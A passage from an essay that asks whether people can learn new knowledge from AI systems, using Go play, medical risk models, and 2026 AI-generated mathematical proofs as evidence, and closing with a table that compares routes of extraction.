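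Some popular evidence in this debate is weaker than it looks. Henrik Karlsson claimed in an essay that the weakest professional Go players had become better than the strongest were before AI. He later corrected this, because the lines on the graph he used showed uncertainty about the average, not the range of players. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* (2026) reports that the top player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choice over 37% of the time. A separate study by Shin and colleagues found a match for about 40% of all the moves in its data, most of which predate AlphaGo, so a match doesn't necessarily mean that a player copied AI. The two figures probably cover different stages of the game, so comparing them doesn't show how much players copy either.

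Another comment on the essay was that players may fail to learn from a program because its best move often seems obvious once shown, so they think they have understood it. But recognising a good move is easier than finding one, much as checking a proof is easier than writing it. A doctor who reads an explanation of the hospital's network and finds it sensible could make the same mistake.

Watching a system also works better in Go than it would in medicine. A player can copy a Go program's move and see how the game develops. The hospital's network gives only a risk, such as 0.9, and doctors learn nothing about the illness by copying that number. They could learn more by changing one measurement at a time and recording how the predicted risk changes, but they would still have to find out whether patients' bodies respond in the same way as the network.

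### Results that arrive as text

In 2026, AI systems produced new knowledge in a form that required no extraction. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant field, and mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

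The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (2026) that the AI's argument had directly inspired people to build another counterexample, to a different claim, and that they had done almost all of the work themselves. This is very good evidence for step 5, because mathematicians took an idea from a machine and used it to solve a new problem.

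Larger results followed. In August, Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (2026) that an OpenAI model had solved ten more significant problems. One concerned quantum games, which the computer scientist Henry Yuen had studied for a couple of years as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Yuen called that research some of his proudest work. In October, Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

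In November, an AI system proved a conjecture that Aaronson had made with Andris Ambainis. The conjecture limits how much a quantum computer can gain over an ordinary one when answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. Researchers had been trying to prove it since 2008. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson welcomed a 19-page proof by two mathematicians that looked approachable and clear, but the problem stayed open for another seven years. The AI's proof came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it.

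These proofs are the clearest evidence so far that AI can reach knowledge that people had not reached. The problems were famous and experts had already tried to solve them, so step 3 is secure. As with the knot theorem, a checked proof settles step 2 and makes step 4 unimportant. But people had to formulate and prove the knot theorem themselves, with help from a network.

The proofs are weaker evidence for the superiority assumption. An AI system that proves a theorem may try many ideas and discard most of them. *Headlines and inside stories* (Schneider, 2026) reports that OpenAI used some 10,000 agents in parallel for a September proof about the equations of fluid flow. The finished argument, like some of AlphaZero's moves, may not have existed in the model's parameters before the search began. If so, nobody could have extracted the proof by examining the model beforehand.

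Interpretability might still recover something that a proof leaves out. A proof shows why a theorem is true, but it need not explain why the system tried one construction and ignored many others. Mathematicians would like to learn how the system picks out promising constructions. They could ask it, but its answer might be no more reliable than an expert's account of an intuition.

Outside mathematics, a written result needs more checking. *Kosmos* (2025) describes an AI system that analyses data, reads the literature and writes reports in runs of up to 12 hours. Of the seven discoveries it presents, three reproduced findings from manuscripts the system had not accessed during its run, and four were new. The three reproductions resemble the experiments with known answers and give some reason to take the new findings seriously. But some of the manuscripts were already public as preprints, so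 the underlying language model might have seen them in training.

A true result can also be uninteresting. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes using Claude to find calculations that occur in more than one science. Many of the connections were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts in each field steered the work towards questions they cared about. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that even in mathematics, Terence Tao warns of a proof overload, with results arriving faster than people can review and absorb them.

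### Results that nobody understands

A result can be correct, important and written down without anyone understanding it. Schneider makes this distinction about the fluid-flow proof, which Lean had verified while mathematicians were still working on it. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone (2026) asks what would happen in physics if AI produced answers that people can't or don't understand. People may only need time to understand some of these answers, but any that they can't understand would fail at step 5 permanently.

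The physicist Mario Krenn hopes to avoid this "dystopia" with new tools that break such solutions into manageable pieces. Suppose an AI system discovered an equation with 4,000 terms that predicts an illness in hospital patients. Another system might find that 3,000 of the terms together measure how well the kidneys work, and that most of the rest measure inflammation. Doctors could then think about two familiar quantities and the few remaining terms.

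Krenn's remedy would bring back the problem of faithfulness, because the second system might offer a simple explanation that only roughly fits the equation. In mathematics, people can check each piece as a separate theorem. In medicine, researchers could recombine the pieces and measure how much of the equation's accuracy remains. They could also test whether doctors who had learned the pieces could predict outcomes for a new kind of patient. If the doctors could not, the pieces would have made the equation easier to describe without giving them the knowledge it contains.

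The routes leave different steps of the argument to be checked:

| Route | 1. Learned | 2. True | 3. New | 4. Faithful | 5. Graspable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a trained model | Needs controls | Needs outside tests | Hard to recognise | Main difficulty | Often hard |
| Build a readable model | Shortcuts are easier to see | Needs outside tests | Limited by the inputs and forms people choose | No separate explanation | Easy if the model is small |
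| Study what a system does | May come from search | Easy to test in games | Likely in Go openings | No claim about the inside | Easy to copy, harder to understand |
| Have a system state its results | May come from search | Settled by proof in mathematics | Clear for famous open problems | Not needed for a proof | Varies, and may take time |
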